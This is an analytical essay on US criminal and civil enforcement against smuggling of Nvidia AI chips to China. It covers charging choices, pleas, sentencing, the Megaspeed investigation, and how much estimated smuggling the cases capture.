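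Prosecutors can avoid the timing problem by relying on a second batch. Yuan's office in Virginia was storing 85 A100s, worth about $663,000, when BIS detained the first batch. Two days later, an employee who was secretly helping the agents removed the Nvidia labels. He believed Yuan had allowed this but had refused to let him attach fake labels, which might look suspicious. If the jury accepts that, Yuan kept helping after he knew the government was investigating. But the employee was interpreting another man's message, and the defense will mention that the employee was seeking permanent residency, although the complaint says he was promised nothing.

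The paperwork for the 85 chips first named a company in Germany and then one in Taiwan. To convict Yuan of an ECRA conspiracy over them, prosecutors would have to prove that the chips were going on to China. The man who made the request about China had registered the German company using his Chinese passport, which is evidence of where the chips would have gone but not proof. For a smuggling charge, prosecutors could instead rely on the labels on the boxes, which described the chips as "contactor controllers."

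The evidence against Gong is mostly about labels. According to the complaint, published by the U.S. Department of Justice, he hired workers to cover Nvidia's labels with those of a fake brand. He added one worker to a group chat whose name meant "stick labels in warehouses," and on April 29, 2025, he told the group to "continue sticking labels tomorrow." The worker did four or five such jobs, drove to them in Gong's car, and told agents that Gong had never explained why the labels had to change. None of Gong's messages quoted in the complaint mentions China or a license.

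Gong could say that he ran a labeling service for a client in Hong Kong and did not ask questions, but the labels count against him. A message in the group chat described new labels that read "adapter module" and "made in China," while agents found others in the warehouse that read "Made in Taiwan." A jury may find it hard to think of an honest reason to call an AI chip an adapter or to give the chips two different countries of origin. The labels are good evidence of concealment, but they do not show that Gong knew about the license requirement or where the chips were going.

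The wording of the two complaints suggests that prosecutors recognized this. Long passages are identical, but the complaint against Gong omits several references to licenses. Yuan's describes an "unlicensed export of controlled" chips in violation of "U.S. export laws," while Gong's describes an export in violation of "U.S. export and other laws." Only Yuan's says that agents found no license for the detained chips. Prosecutors may have wanted a charge against Gong that they could prove from false labels and filings alone. Different agents swore the complaints, four days apart, so some of the differences could come from drafting.

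The complaint against Gong lists both conspiracy under Section 371 and smuggling. The 10-year maximum must come from the smuggling statute, since Section 371 allows only five. The charges at trial may differ from the complaints. On the evidence in the complaints, smuggling looks easier to prove against Gong than an ECRA conspiracy does against Yuan. Adding a smuggling count over the 85 chips would make Yuan's conviction more likely.

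### The Tampa defendants

In Tampa, prosecutors charged many more counts over far fewer chips. The U.S. Department of Justice listed them by defendant.

| Count | Hon Ning Ho | Brian Raymond | Cham Li | Jing Chen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy to violate ECRA | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ECRA violation | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Smuggling | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Conspiracy to launder money | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Money laundering | 9 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
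| Total | 18 | 12 | 4 | 4 |

Ho's maximum sentences add up to 330 years, though no judge would impose them all consecutively. Charging him with many counts lets prosecutors drop some in a plea bargain and still seek a conviction on the others if one fails. By contrast, the U.S. Department of Justice charged Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, with only three counts over servers worth more than $300 million.

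The four men's roles differed. Ho and Li owned Janford Realtor, which prosecutors say never handled any real estate and served as a front for buying chips. Raymond's electronics company in Alabama supplied the chips. Ho's four ECRA counts probably correspond to the four exports in the indictment, two completed and two that agents stopped. Raymond can argue that he made domestic sales and did not know what his customers would do with the chips, so the counts against him depend heavily on what those customers told him.

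That would make Ho, Li or Chen a valuable witness against Raymond. Li and Chen also have less to lose by admitting their part, because they face fewer counts. A guilty plea could still lead to deportation for both, since they are Chinese nationals. Prosecutors who needed their testimony would have to keep them in the country until the trial.

It is unclear whether any of the four has entered a plea, had a count dropped, agreed to cooperate or been sentenced. News coverage does not appear to have reported any of these outcomes, and the Justice Department's announcement dates from the day after the arrests. The docket in the Middle District of Florida would show how each count ended. Without that information, the case shows how prosecutors combine charges but not which charges they can prove.

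### Why both sides bargain

A guilty plea spares prosecutors from proving at trial what happened abroad. They do not need a certificate from a bank in Kuala Lumpur or a deposition from a warehouse manager. If an informant in Shenzhen gave them the first lead, they are much less likely to have to choose between exposing him and dropping a count. They also avoid disputes like the one in Houston over White House records.

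A plea can also give prosecutors a witness who was in the group chat and can explain what the messages meant. This testimony is most useful when the remaining defendants deny knowing the chips were going to China.

A plea can limit the defendant's sentence because prosecutors can agree to a count with a lower maximum. Federal sentencing guidelines also recommend less time for people who accept responsibility. If a defendant gives substantial help against others, prosecutors can ask the judge to go below the recommended range. Under one type of agreement, the two sides settle on a particular sentence, and the defendant can withdraw the plea if the judge rejects it. Most agreements do not include these terms, so the judge can impose a longer sentence than either side expected.

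Dropping a count may shorten a smuggler's sentence less than expected, because judges can often consider related conduct from dropped charges when they calculate the recommended range. For example, a smuggler who is charged over ten shipments and pleads guilty to one may still get a sentence that reflects all ten.

Hsu was free on bond after his plea, while Yuan and Gong were in custody when the charges became public. But CyberScoop reports that Hsu's plea agreement included a warning that he could lose his American citizenship and be deported.

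The timing of Hsu's plea may have helped investigators, because the case remained sealed until agents had arrested the other two men. This is consistent with cooperation but does not prove that he cooperated. The complaints against Yuan and Gong do not attribute any information to Hsu and cite shipping records for where his chips went.

### Does a lesser count mean a lesser sentence?

A smuggling conviction over $160 million worth of chips may not be a failure, even though the maximum sentence is 10 years and ECRA allows 20. The sentencing guidelines can recommend the same term for both crimes, because the section on evading export controls applies to ECRA violations and also to smuggling when the goods are export-controlled chips. The guidelines are advisory, but judges must calculate the range before choosing a sentence.

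That section has long set a starting level of 26 for evading "national security controls." For someone with no criminal record, level 26 means a range of 63 to 78 months in prison. A prompt guilty plea normally lowers it to level 23, or 46 to 57 months. Both ranges are below the 10-year maximum for smuggling, so replacing an ECRA count with a smuggling count would not change them. The five-year maximum under Section 371 would limit the range only after a trial.

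For other export controls, the starting level is 14, which a plea reduces to 12, or 10 to 16 months. Starting at 26 rather than 14 therefore makes a difference of about three years after a plea, far more than the choice between ECRA and smuggling charges. The Houston complaints state that BIS controls the A100, H100 and H200 for reasons of "regional stability" and "anti-terrorism," which helps the defense. But they also quote BIS as saying that the rules are meant to protect national security, which helps prosecutors. In *United States v. McKeeve* (1997), a case about computers for Libya, the First Circuit read "national security controls" broadly, which also favors prosecutors.

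A sentence in Los Angeles shows how short the term can be. Clough (2026) reported in *Calif. Resident Pleads Guilty To Shipping AI Chips To China* that a Chinese national had admitted a conspiracy charge over chips worth "tens of millions of dollars." Five months later, a judge in the same federal district sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips to China (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). Neither report's opening names the defendant, but both probably concern one of the two people behind ALX Solutions, because the US Department of Justice used the same phrase for the chips' value in that case. The department had originally charged both of them under ECRA.

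A sentence of a year and a day fits the range for level 12 after a plea. The judge may have used the lower starting level, or may have started at 26 and gone far below the range, for example because the defendant cooperated. It is unclear whether the conspiracy charge was under ECRA or Section 371. If it was under ECRA, even a count with a 20-year maximum led to only about a year in prison.

A lesser count can lead to a longer sentence than that. Lim Yong Nam, the Singaporean extradited from Indonesia over radio modules for Iran, pleaded guilty to conspiring to defraud the United States, which carries a five-year maximum, and received 40 months. His case involved parts found in roadside bombs, so it is only a rough guide to the sentence a chip smuggler would get.

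Hsu's sentence would be a better test, because his chips were worth so much and he pleaded guilty to lesser counts. The judge was due to sentence him on February 18, 2026, but news outlets do not seem to have reported the result. On the evidence so far, a lesser count is not a failure in itself, but too few defendants have been sentenced to show that it usually leads to the same punishment as a more serious one.

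A smuggling conviction also lets BIS bar the person from exporting American goods for up to 10 years, just as an ECRA conviction does. For a trader whose business depends on American chips, that ban could matter more than several extra months in prison.

### What a plea leaves untested

Before accepting a guilty plea, a judge must find a factual basis for it. The defendant usually provides one by agreeing to a statement that prosecutors drafted. No defense lawyer cross-examines the agent who traced the shipments, and no jury decides whether a message about "embargo" proves knowledge of the law. A plea is good evidence of what the defendant did, but he may have admitted a disputed fact because the offer was attractive.

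Pleas also prevent appeals that would settle the law. Defendants who plead guilty normally give up most of their right to appeal, so a higher court may never decide how the case law on guns and riflescopes applies to a chip exporter who knew he was breaking some rule but not which one. It may also never decide whether a false label is enough for a smuggling conviction when prosecutors cannot prove the chips were going to China. Prosecutors and defense lawyers then have to estimate how a court would rule, and that uncertainty encourages both sides to make another deal.

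Sun's plea does not settle these questions for Wally Liaw, the Super Micro co-founder awaiting trial in Manhattan. Jurors may hear about the plea when they assess Sun's credibility, but they cannot treat it as proof that Liaw is guilty. A plea to a lesser count settles even less, because a defendant who pleads guilty to a false export filing admits that he knew the filing was false, but not necessarily that the goods needed a license.

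### Civil penalties

If prosecutors cannot prove what a shipper knew, the case may end with a civil penalty from BIS. BIS sends the company a letter listing the alleged violations, and an administrative law judge can hold a hearing. BIS only has to show that a violation more likely than not occurred, and it does not have to prove that an unlicensed export was willful. Most companies settle before a hearing.

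BIS penalties can be large, because the maximum can be twice the value of the transaction. That is about $1.3 million for the 85 A100s stored at Yuan's office and about $60 million for the roughly $30 million in goods from the New Jersey warehouse. BIS would still have to prove that whoever it penalized had violated the rules.

In April 2023 Seagate, an American maker of hard drives, agreed to pay BIS $300 million over sales to Huawei. Seagate had argued that the export rule did not cover its foreign-made drives. A sincere mistake about the rule was not a defense in the civil case, but it would have been one in a criminal trial, where prosecutors would have had to prove that people at the company knew the sales were unlawful.

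The civil route helps more with the problem of proving intent than with the other obstacles. BIS must still show that the shipment needed a license, so it may need the same evidence from Malaysia about where the chips went, and it has less power than a grand jury to get it. Someone who only attached labels did not export anything himself, so BIS would have to accuse him of helping or causing a violation, and some of those charges require knowledge. A front company can also close without paying a penalty.

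Companies may also challenge the process. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that defendants have a right to a jury trial when the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks civil penalties for fraud. An exporter could make a similar argument against BIS, but it would probably be harder to win because the Court has traditionally given Congress more freedom to let agencies decide matters of foreign commerce.

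A civil case can follow a failed prosecution. In *One Lot Emerald Cut Stones v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court let the government seek forfeiture of jewels in a civil case after a jury had acquitted a man of smuggling them into the country. The acquittal meant only that prosecutors had not proved their case beyond a reasonable doubt. If a jury acquitted Yuan because it doubted that he had the required knowledge, BIS could still try to penalize him or his company over the same chips.

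## Schemes that never reach court and what the case record shows

In November 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) counted 17 defendants in six AI chip smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. The six public cases, from ALX Solutions to Earthmade Computer, match that total, with 16 people and one company, Hao Global. Smugglers had probably sent several hundred thousand chips to China by the end of 2025, and the six cases can account for only part of them.

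### Schemes that nobody detects

No one involved in a successful scheme has a reason to report it, because the server maker gets paid, the buyer gets the chips, and the middlemen keep their margin. Investigators therefore depend heavily on luck and informants, such as the anonymous emailer who led BIS to the Zheng case.

Journalists have sometimes found smugglers more easily than prosecutors have. In his 2025 *Written Testimony* to the House science committee, Allen says reporters at The Information interviewed members of eight separate H100 smuggling networks in mid-2024. Each provided evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. The first of the six American cases came about a year later. Smugglers may exaggerate when they talk to reporters, and prosecutors may since have charged some of the same people. But a reporter can promise a source anonymity and publish his account without the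 name, shipment and witness that a prosecutor needs.

Customs statistics also suggest that a lot of smuggling goes undetected. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of work by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, compares Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch says the gap is consistent with about $3 billion in smuggled chips.

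Part of the $3 billion gap has more innocent explanations. Importing countries often record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they think the goods are going next. A server built in Malaysia and sold through a third country could appear in China's figures as an import from Malaysia, but not in Malaysia's as an export to China. Many servers also contain no restricted chips. Investigators can use the gap to decide which route to look at, but they can't identify an exporter from it.

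### Lawful ways to get the same computing power

Some of what looks like smuggling is legal. In November 2026 CBS News reported that Chinese-owned companies in the United States had obtained Nvidia chips and that some of these companies had then leased or sold the chips to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

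When a distributor in California sells servers to a Chinese-owned company in Texas, the servers stay in the United States, so nobody has exported anything. What the Texas company does next may or may not be a crime. In 2024, for example, it could usually sell the servers without a license to a Malaysian-owned business for use in Malaysia, but it needed a license to ship them to its own data center there if its ultimate parent was in China.

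Renting computing power is even further from smuggling. A company in Beijing can pay for time on H100s in a Malaysian data center without taking delivery of a chip. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) described this as generally permitted, subject to sanctions lists and limits on how customers use the computing power. BIS has since restricted exports to data centers that will provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, but that does not make earlier rentals illegal.

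A lawful rental business in Malaysia and a front company for smugglers may both have Chinese customers, Chinese money and a sudden need for thousands of chips, which makes them hard for investigators to tell apart. Agents can spend a year investigating such a company and find that it has complied with its contracts.

### No defendant, no evidence or no time

Sometimes agents can show that chips reached China but can't find anyone to charge. The server maker may have believed a false certificate, the freight forwarder may have asked no questions, and the people who knew the whole plan may live in Shenzhen. Prosecutors can't easily solve this by charging a company and combining what its employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the First Circuit let a jury combine employees' knowledge to decide what a bank knew, but courts have been much more reluctant to establish criminal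 intent that way.

The people who handle the chips at the end of the smuggling chain are the hardest to prosecute. Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China. Local police have no reason to arrest dealers there, so the dealers advertise online and talk to foreign journalists.

In other cases the bank and freight records remain in a transit country until the five-year limit has passed. Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* (2026) reports that David Peters, the senior BIS official for enforcement, has publicly supported raising the limit to ten years. Congress could extend the limit for shipments that prosecutors can still charge, but not for cases that have already expired, because the Supreme Court held in *Stogner v. California* (2003) that the Constitution forbids reviving them.

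### When officials choose something other than prosecution

Prosecution is slow, and officials may have quicker ways to keep chips out of China. If customs officers seize a crate of H200s at Los Angeles airport, they stop the shipment without anyone having to prove what the shipper knew. The owner may give up the goods rather than come forward and explain the label. If nobody claims them, the government can usually keep them without a trial. BIS can also put the buyer on the Entity List, which requires far less evidence than a conviction.

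Intelligence agencies may prefer to keep watching a smuggler rather than have him arrested. A broker in Singapore who supplies five Chinese laboratories, for example, can reveal more about what they are building while he is free than after his arrest. Prosecutors can use recordings made under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act at trial, but the attorney general has to approve their use and the government has to notify the defendant. An agency may decide that convicting one broker does not justify the risk of exposing its methods.

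When a smuggling scheme never reaches court, the public rarely learns whether investigators chose to keep watching a suspect or failed to notice him, because the two look the same from outside.

### How many investigators there are

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, gave Congress the current enforcement figures in July 2026. Kessler also asked for more than twice as much funding in *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026). The agency-wide figures come from Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*.

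| | Fiscal year 2026 | Requested for fiscal year 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials stationed overseas | 25 | 65 |
| Budget of the whole agency | $235 million | $450 million |

The request is not a budget. Congress decides what BIS gets, and it had not yet done so when Kessler testified.

In June 2025 Kessler told a House subcommittee that BIS had 12 export control officers abroad and wanted 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). BIS now has 25 officials abroad, which is still very few for the whole world. They and their colleagues at home enforce every US export control on commercial goods, including those on aircraft parts for Iran and machine tools for Russia. The Super Micro servers that prosecutors say went to China in a few weeks of 2025 were worth about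 four times the enforcement unit's annual budget.

Kessler said that his officials have "more cases and leads than they can handle." He was asking for money, so he had an interest in saying so, but the numbers make his claim plausible. A scheme could therefore also escape prosecution because no agent ever has time to open a file on a tip about it.

It is hard to say how many agents would be enough. GAO, Congress's audit agency, found that BIS's funded positions rose from 403 in 2013 to 585 in 2024, and that BIS had no long-term plan for working out how many people it needed.

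Budget pressure may also influence which cases agents choose. BIS imposed $324 million in penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024, and Kessler cited this as evidence of success. Sheppard Mullin quotes the commerce secretary as telling Congress that enforcement agents bring in between three and ten times their cost in fines each year. If Congress judges the agency by the fines it collects, agents have a reason to pursue an American manufacturer that can pay a fine rather than a front company in Kuala Lumpur that can't and takes longer to investigate.

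More agents would help detect schemes and pursue neglected leads. They would also let investigations start earlier, making cases less likely to expire at the five-year limit. But they would do little to help convict a buyer who stays in Shenzhen.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a cloud computing company based in Singapore, had been the subject of a long, large investigation by early December 2026, but nobody had publicly charged it with a crime. The company denies wrongdoing.

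Reuters found $13.3 billion in contracts with Nvidia in Megaspeed's internal records, according to International Business Times' *Megaspeed Made $13 Billion Worth of Deals With Nvidia for AI-Related Hardware* (2026). The same report says selling the hardware to Megaspeed would not have been illegal under the US restrictions. The contract total does not measure deliveries, but Bloomberg reporting quoted by Epoch AI put Megaspeed's actual imports of Nvidia hardware at $4.6 billion or more by November 2025.

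The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to the company. That month BIS agents inspected Megaspeed with Singapore's police and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Department of Justice then took over the criminal investigation.

Little of this was public at the time. In October 2025, Senator Cotton's office (2025) published a letter asking the commerce secretary to investigate Megaspeed, which the Commerce Department had already been doing for about a year. The two departments first confirmed the investigation in a joint statement on November 17, 2026. They said they don't usually comment on open investigations but wanted to correct inaccurate reports. The statement refers to "any criminal conduct that may have occurred," which leaves open whether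 there was any.

The Commerce Department had by then paused its own inquiry at the Justice Department's request, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). Such pauses are common when two agencies look at the same facts, since a civil inquiry can show the target what the criminal investigators know. But an outsider could easily have mistaken the pause for a loss of interest.

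On November 23 BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. They now need a license for anything covered by the EAR, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the reason, a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in diversion, and notes that the rule does not say a diversion took place. Some press coverage has gone further. The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* (2026) says US authorities allege that Megaspeed has diverted chips to China. It also reports that Singapore's prime minister said his country's investigation would continue.

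Megaspeed said in December 2025 that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had inspected its sites over six months and confirmed there was no evidence of violations, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Nvidia says the claims of diversion were investigated and debunked in 2025. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote in a statement to Congress in December 2026 that to the best of his knowledge Megaspeed did not divert chips. The US government has not endorsed these accounts. Its joint statement mentions the June 2025 inspection but not what the agents found.

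Much of the suspicion comes from a gap between the at least 136,000 Nvidia chips that Megaspeed had imported by November 2025 and the servers and racks that Nvidia's staff cataloged at its sites, which were equivalent to about 86,000 chips. The other 50,000 or so could be in China, but they could also have been in transit, in a warehouse, at a site nobody visited, or with another lawful user. According to Cotton's letter, US officials found chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data center, which is odd for a cloud company but also means those chips were in Malaysia. Epoch AI considers it possible that none of the missing chips went to China.

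CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips. The lawyers could remove most of the suspicion by matching serial numbers from Nvidia's invoices to working machines. But a company can usually decide whether anyone else sees what its lawyers find.

Prosecutors might also look at who owns Megaspeed, because shipments to Malaysia have needed a license since November 2023 if the buyer's ultimate parent is in China. Accounts of its ownership differ. Cotton's letter calls Megaspeed a spin-off of 7Road, which it describes as a Chinese government-owned cloud company. *메가스피드 "앨리스 황과 현재 무관…우린 합법 사업 하고 있어* (박, 2026) describes 7Road as a games company in Shenzhen and says that Alice Huang took over its Singapore subsidiary in 2023, when the subsidiary was renamed.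 Megaspeed says she left in August 2025. If the second account is right, 7Road may no longer have been the parent when the relevant chips were shipped.

Two years without a charge is weak evidence either way. The Zheng case took about that long to go from the anonymous email to the complaint, and it concerned two orders that never shipped. For a shipment in mid-2024, prosecutors have until mid-2029 to bring charges. Megaspeed may be innocent, the evidence may be in Malaysia, or a grand jury may be hearing witnesses now.

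### How much of the smuggling the charges cover

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved 660,000 H100-equivalents to China through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so one A100 counts as about 0.3 and one B200 as about 2.5.

Epoch estimated the number in two ways. The first starts with the total from publicly alleged diversions, lowers it for claims that may be wrong, then raises it for schemes nobody has noticed. This gives a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by how much each probably sells, and gives 700,000. The final estimate combines the two.

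For comparison, the chips in the criminal cases total about 7,300 H100-equivalents. CyberScoop reports more than 7,000 H100s and H200s in the Houston case, each counted as one H100-equivalent. The 400 A100s in the Tampa case count as 126, and accounts of the Los Angeles complaint against ALX mention a little over 200 H100s.

For the Super Micro case, prosecutors give a value and not a number of chips. Epoch treats the full $2.5 billion of servers as about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. That works out at $31,250 per chip, including its share of the server, and 1.76 H100-equivalents per chip. The $510 million of servers that prosecutors say went to China in April and May 2025 would then have contained:

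- $510 million ÷ $31,250 = about 16,300 chips
- 16,300 × 1.76 = about 28,800 H100-equivalents

The price of $31,250 per chip is plausible. Greg Lui of Earthmade allegedly paid about $280,000 per server, or $35,000 per chip if each server held the usual eight. The Earthmade case came after Epoch published its estimate. At $31,250 per chip, the $300 million of servers in that case would have held about 9,600 chips, and the table counts each chip as one H100-equivalent.

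| Chips counted | H100-equivalents | Share of 660,000 | Share if the true total is 1.6 million or 290,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houston, Tampa and Los Angeles | 7,300 | 1.1% | 0.5% or 2.5% |
| Adding $510 million of Super Micro servers | 36,100 | 5.5% | 2.3% or 12% |
| Adding Earthmade | 45,700 | 6.9% | 2.9% or 16% |
| Counting all $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers | 157,900 | 24% | 9.9% or 54% |

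The charges specifically describe roughly one-twentieth of the computing power that smugglers probably moved. Changing the price makes little difference, since the second row would be 6.6% at $25,000 per chip and 4.5% at $40,000.

How much of the $2.5 billion went to China does matter. The indictment gives a figure only for those few weeks, but it says that most of the servers the Southeast Asian company ordered at the defendants' direction ended up there. Epoch assumes that between half and all of them did. If half did, all the cases together would cover about 13% of the median estimate.

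Some of the smaller figures are uncertain too. In the Houston case, Epoch AI counts only the 1,776 H100s that it believes reached China, based on the plea agreement. The figure of 7,000 probably includes chips that never arrived, because agents seized some of them. Epoch's figure for ALX, about 1,600, is higher than the one used here. Using Epoch's figures for both cases would reduce the first row from 1.1% to 0.5%. The 400 A100s in the Tampa case already exclude the two shipments that agents stopped, and the 750 servers in the Zheng case are not counted because nobody delivered them.

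The periods don't match either. Epoch's estimate covers shipments through 2025, and prosecutors can still bring charges over most of them. New charges will raise the share even if enforcement doesn't improve.

A deeper problem is that the two sides of the division are not independent, because Epoch built its estimate partly from these same cases. To allow for undetected schemes, it assumed that between 10% and 80% of diverted chips are detected, with a median of 25%. It based that figure partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. A low share in the table therefore partly reflects the assumption that most smuggling goes undetected, and citing it as evidence for that assumption would be circular.

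The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. That fits with Epoch's figures, but Epoch borrowed much of its method for the Chinese market from CNAS, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent.

A second ratio does not depend on the guess about detection. Epoch lists about 282,000 H100-equivalents that someone has publicly alleged to be missing or diverted, including in news reports. The US criminal cases on that list account for about half, nearly all of it from Super Micro, and the Singapore fraud case accounts for another 6%. Megaspeed, which nobody has charged, accounts for 39%.

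### Who appears in the record

The cases are a poor sample of smuggling because each got past obstacles that keep other schemes out of court. Of the 16 people in these cases, only Steven Chang, the Super Micro manager in Taiwan, is publicly known to be at large. None is known to have run the Chinese company that finally used the chips. The indictments alone could give the impression that small traders in California, Texas and Florida do most of the smuggling, because those are the people agents could arrest.

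Explicit messages are overrepresented in the case record for a similar reason. Stanley Zheng told a partner in writing not to mention China, and agents found incriminating messages on phones at the ALX office. Prosecutors need evidence like this to prove willfulness, so they charge the people who left it. Many brokers may discuss destinations only in person, or take care never to learn them. The record can't show how many do, so it isn't good evidence that smugglers are careless.

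Intercepted shipments are also overrepresented in the case record. Agents stopped chips in Tampa and seized chips in Houston, and an intercepted crate gives prosecutors the goods, the label and a date. Agents can intercept shipments only where they have authority, so the record is more likely to include chips that pass through an American airport or warehouse. A scheme that diverts chips on their way from an Asian factory to a foreign buyer may still violate the EAR, but American customs officers never have a chance to inspect the shipment.

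A scheme's size probably affects whether it reaches court. A very large scheme involves more people, more paperwork and more chances for somebody to talk, while a very small one may not be worth an agent's time. We can infer little from these extremes about a mid-sized scheme, say a broker who has moved 500 chips a year since 2023.

### What the number of cases can't tell us

Six investigations don't show whether smuggling is rare or out of control, because the total depends on what share of schemes agents find. There would be about 12 schemes if agents find half of them, and 60 if they find one in ten. The number of cases also doesn't reflect their size, since the Super Micro case involves hundreds of times as many chips as the one in Tampa.

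A rise in cases would be just as hard to interpret. Prosecutors announced three cases in 2025 and three in 2026. If they had announced six in 2026, the increase could have come from more smuggling, more enforcement agents, or an old investigation reaching court.

Deterrence is even harder to measure, because a freight forwarder who read about Earthmade and turned down a suspicious order would not appear in any statistic. Prices in China might be a better guide. Epoch notes that dealers there could charge 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. If enforcement makes smuggling riskier, that premium should rise. But it would also rise if Chinese companies wanted more chips, so a researcher would have to separate the two causes, perhaps by comparing restricted chips with similar ones that anyone can buy.

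The absence of a case also doesn't show whether a company is guilty or innocent. Officials may have cleared the company, be preparing to indict it, or not know it exists. Being on the Entity List doesn't prove guilt either, since BIS can list a company for what it might do.

### Whether the record is catching up

A more optimistic reading is that it is too early to judge enforcement by today's cases, because more may follow. Criminal cases lag behind the conduct, sometimes by years, so the charges public in 2026 mostly describe smuggling from 2023 to 2025. Prosecutors charged Zheng, Kelly and English nearly three years after the conspiracy allegedly began. Lui's indictment came about two years after the last payments it describes.

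The cases have also become more serious. The 2025 cases ranged from a few million dollars to $160 million. The 2026 cases include an order worth $170 million, shipments worth more than $300 million, and a scheme involving $2.5 billion of servers. The defendants in the last case include a co-founder of the manufacturer and the general manager of its Taiwan office. Prosecutors in Taiwan have also charged employees of Nvidia and Super Micro. Compliance officers now have to consider the risk of prison for colleagues as well as fines.

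Epoch points out that detecting smuggling is easier than intercepting it, because investigators who arrest a repeat offender can also uncover his earlier shipments. Willy Sun's plea may lead to people nobody has named yet.

I find this argument persuasive about timing and less so about the rest.

The cases may be larger because smuggling grew. Epoch estimates that the trade tripled, from about 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, so cases would have grown even if their quality had not improved. The increase in value also depends heavily on the Super Micro indictment. Without it, the 2026 cases total about $470 million, and more than a third of that is an order that never shipped.

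Waiting also won't correct every bias in the record. More time lets prosecutors get bank records from Malaysia and persuade one broker to testify against another, but it won't help them if the buyer stays in Shenzhen or if nobody put the scheme in writing.

The optimistic reading can be checked because of the five-year limit. By the end of 2029, most of the charges prosecutors will ever bring over 2024 shipments should be public, apart from sealed indictments, long-running conspiracies and cases where a court has paused the time limit. If delay is the main reason for the small share today, the cases should by then cover much more of the estimated total for 2024. If they still cover only a few percent, either most schemes are escaping prosecution or the estimates are too high.
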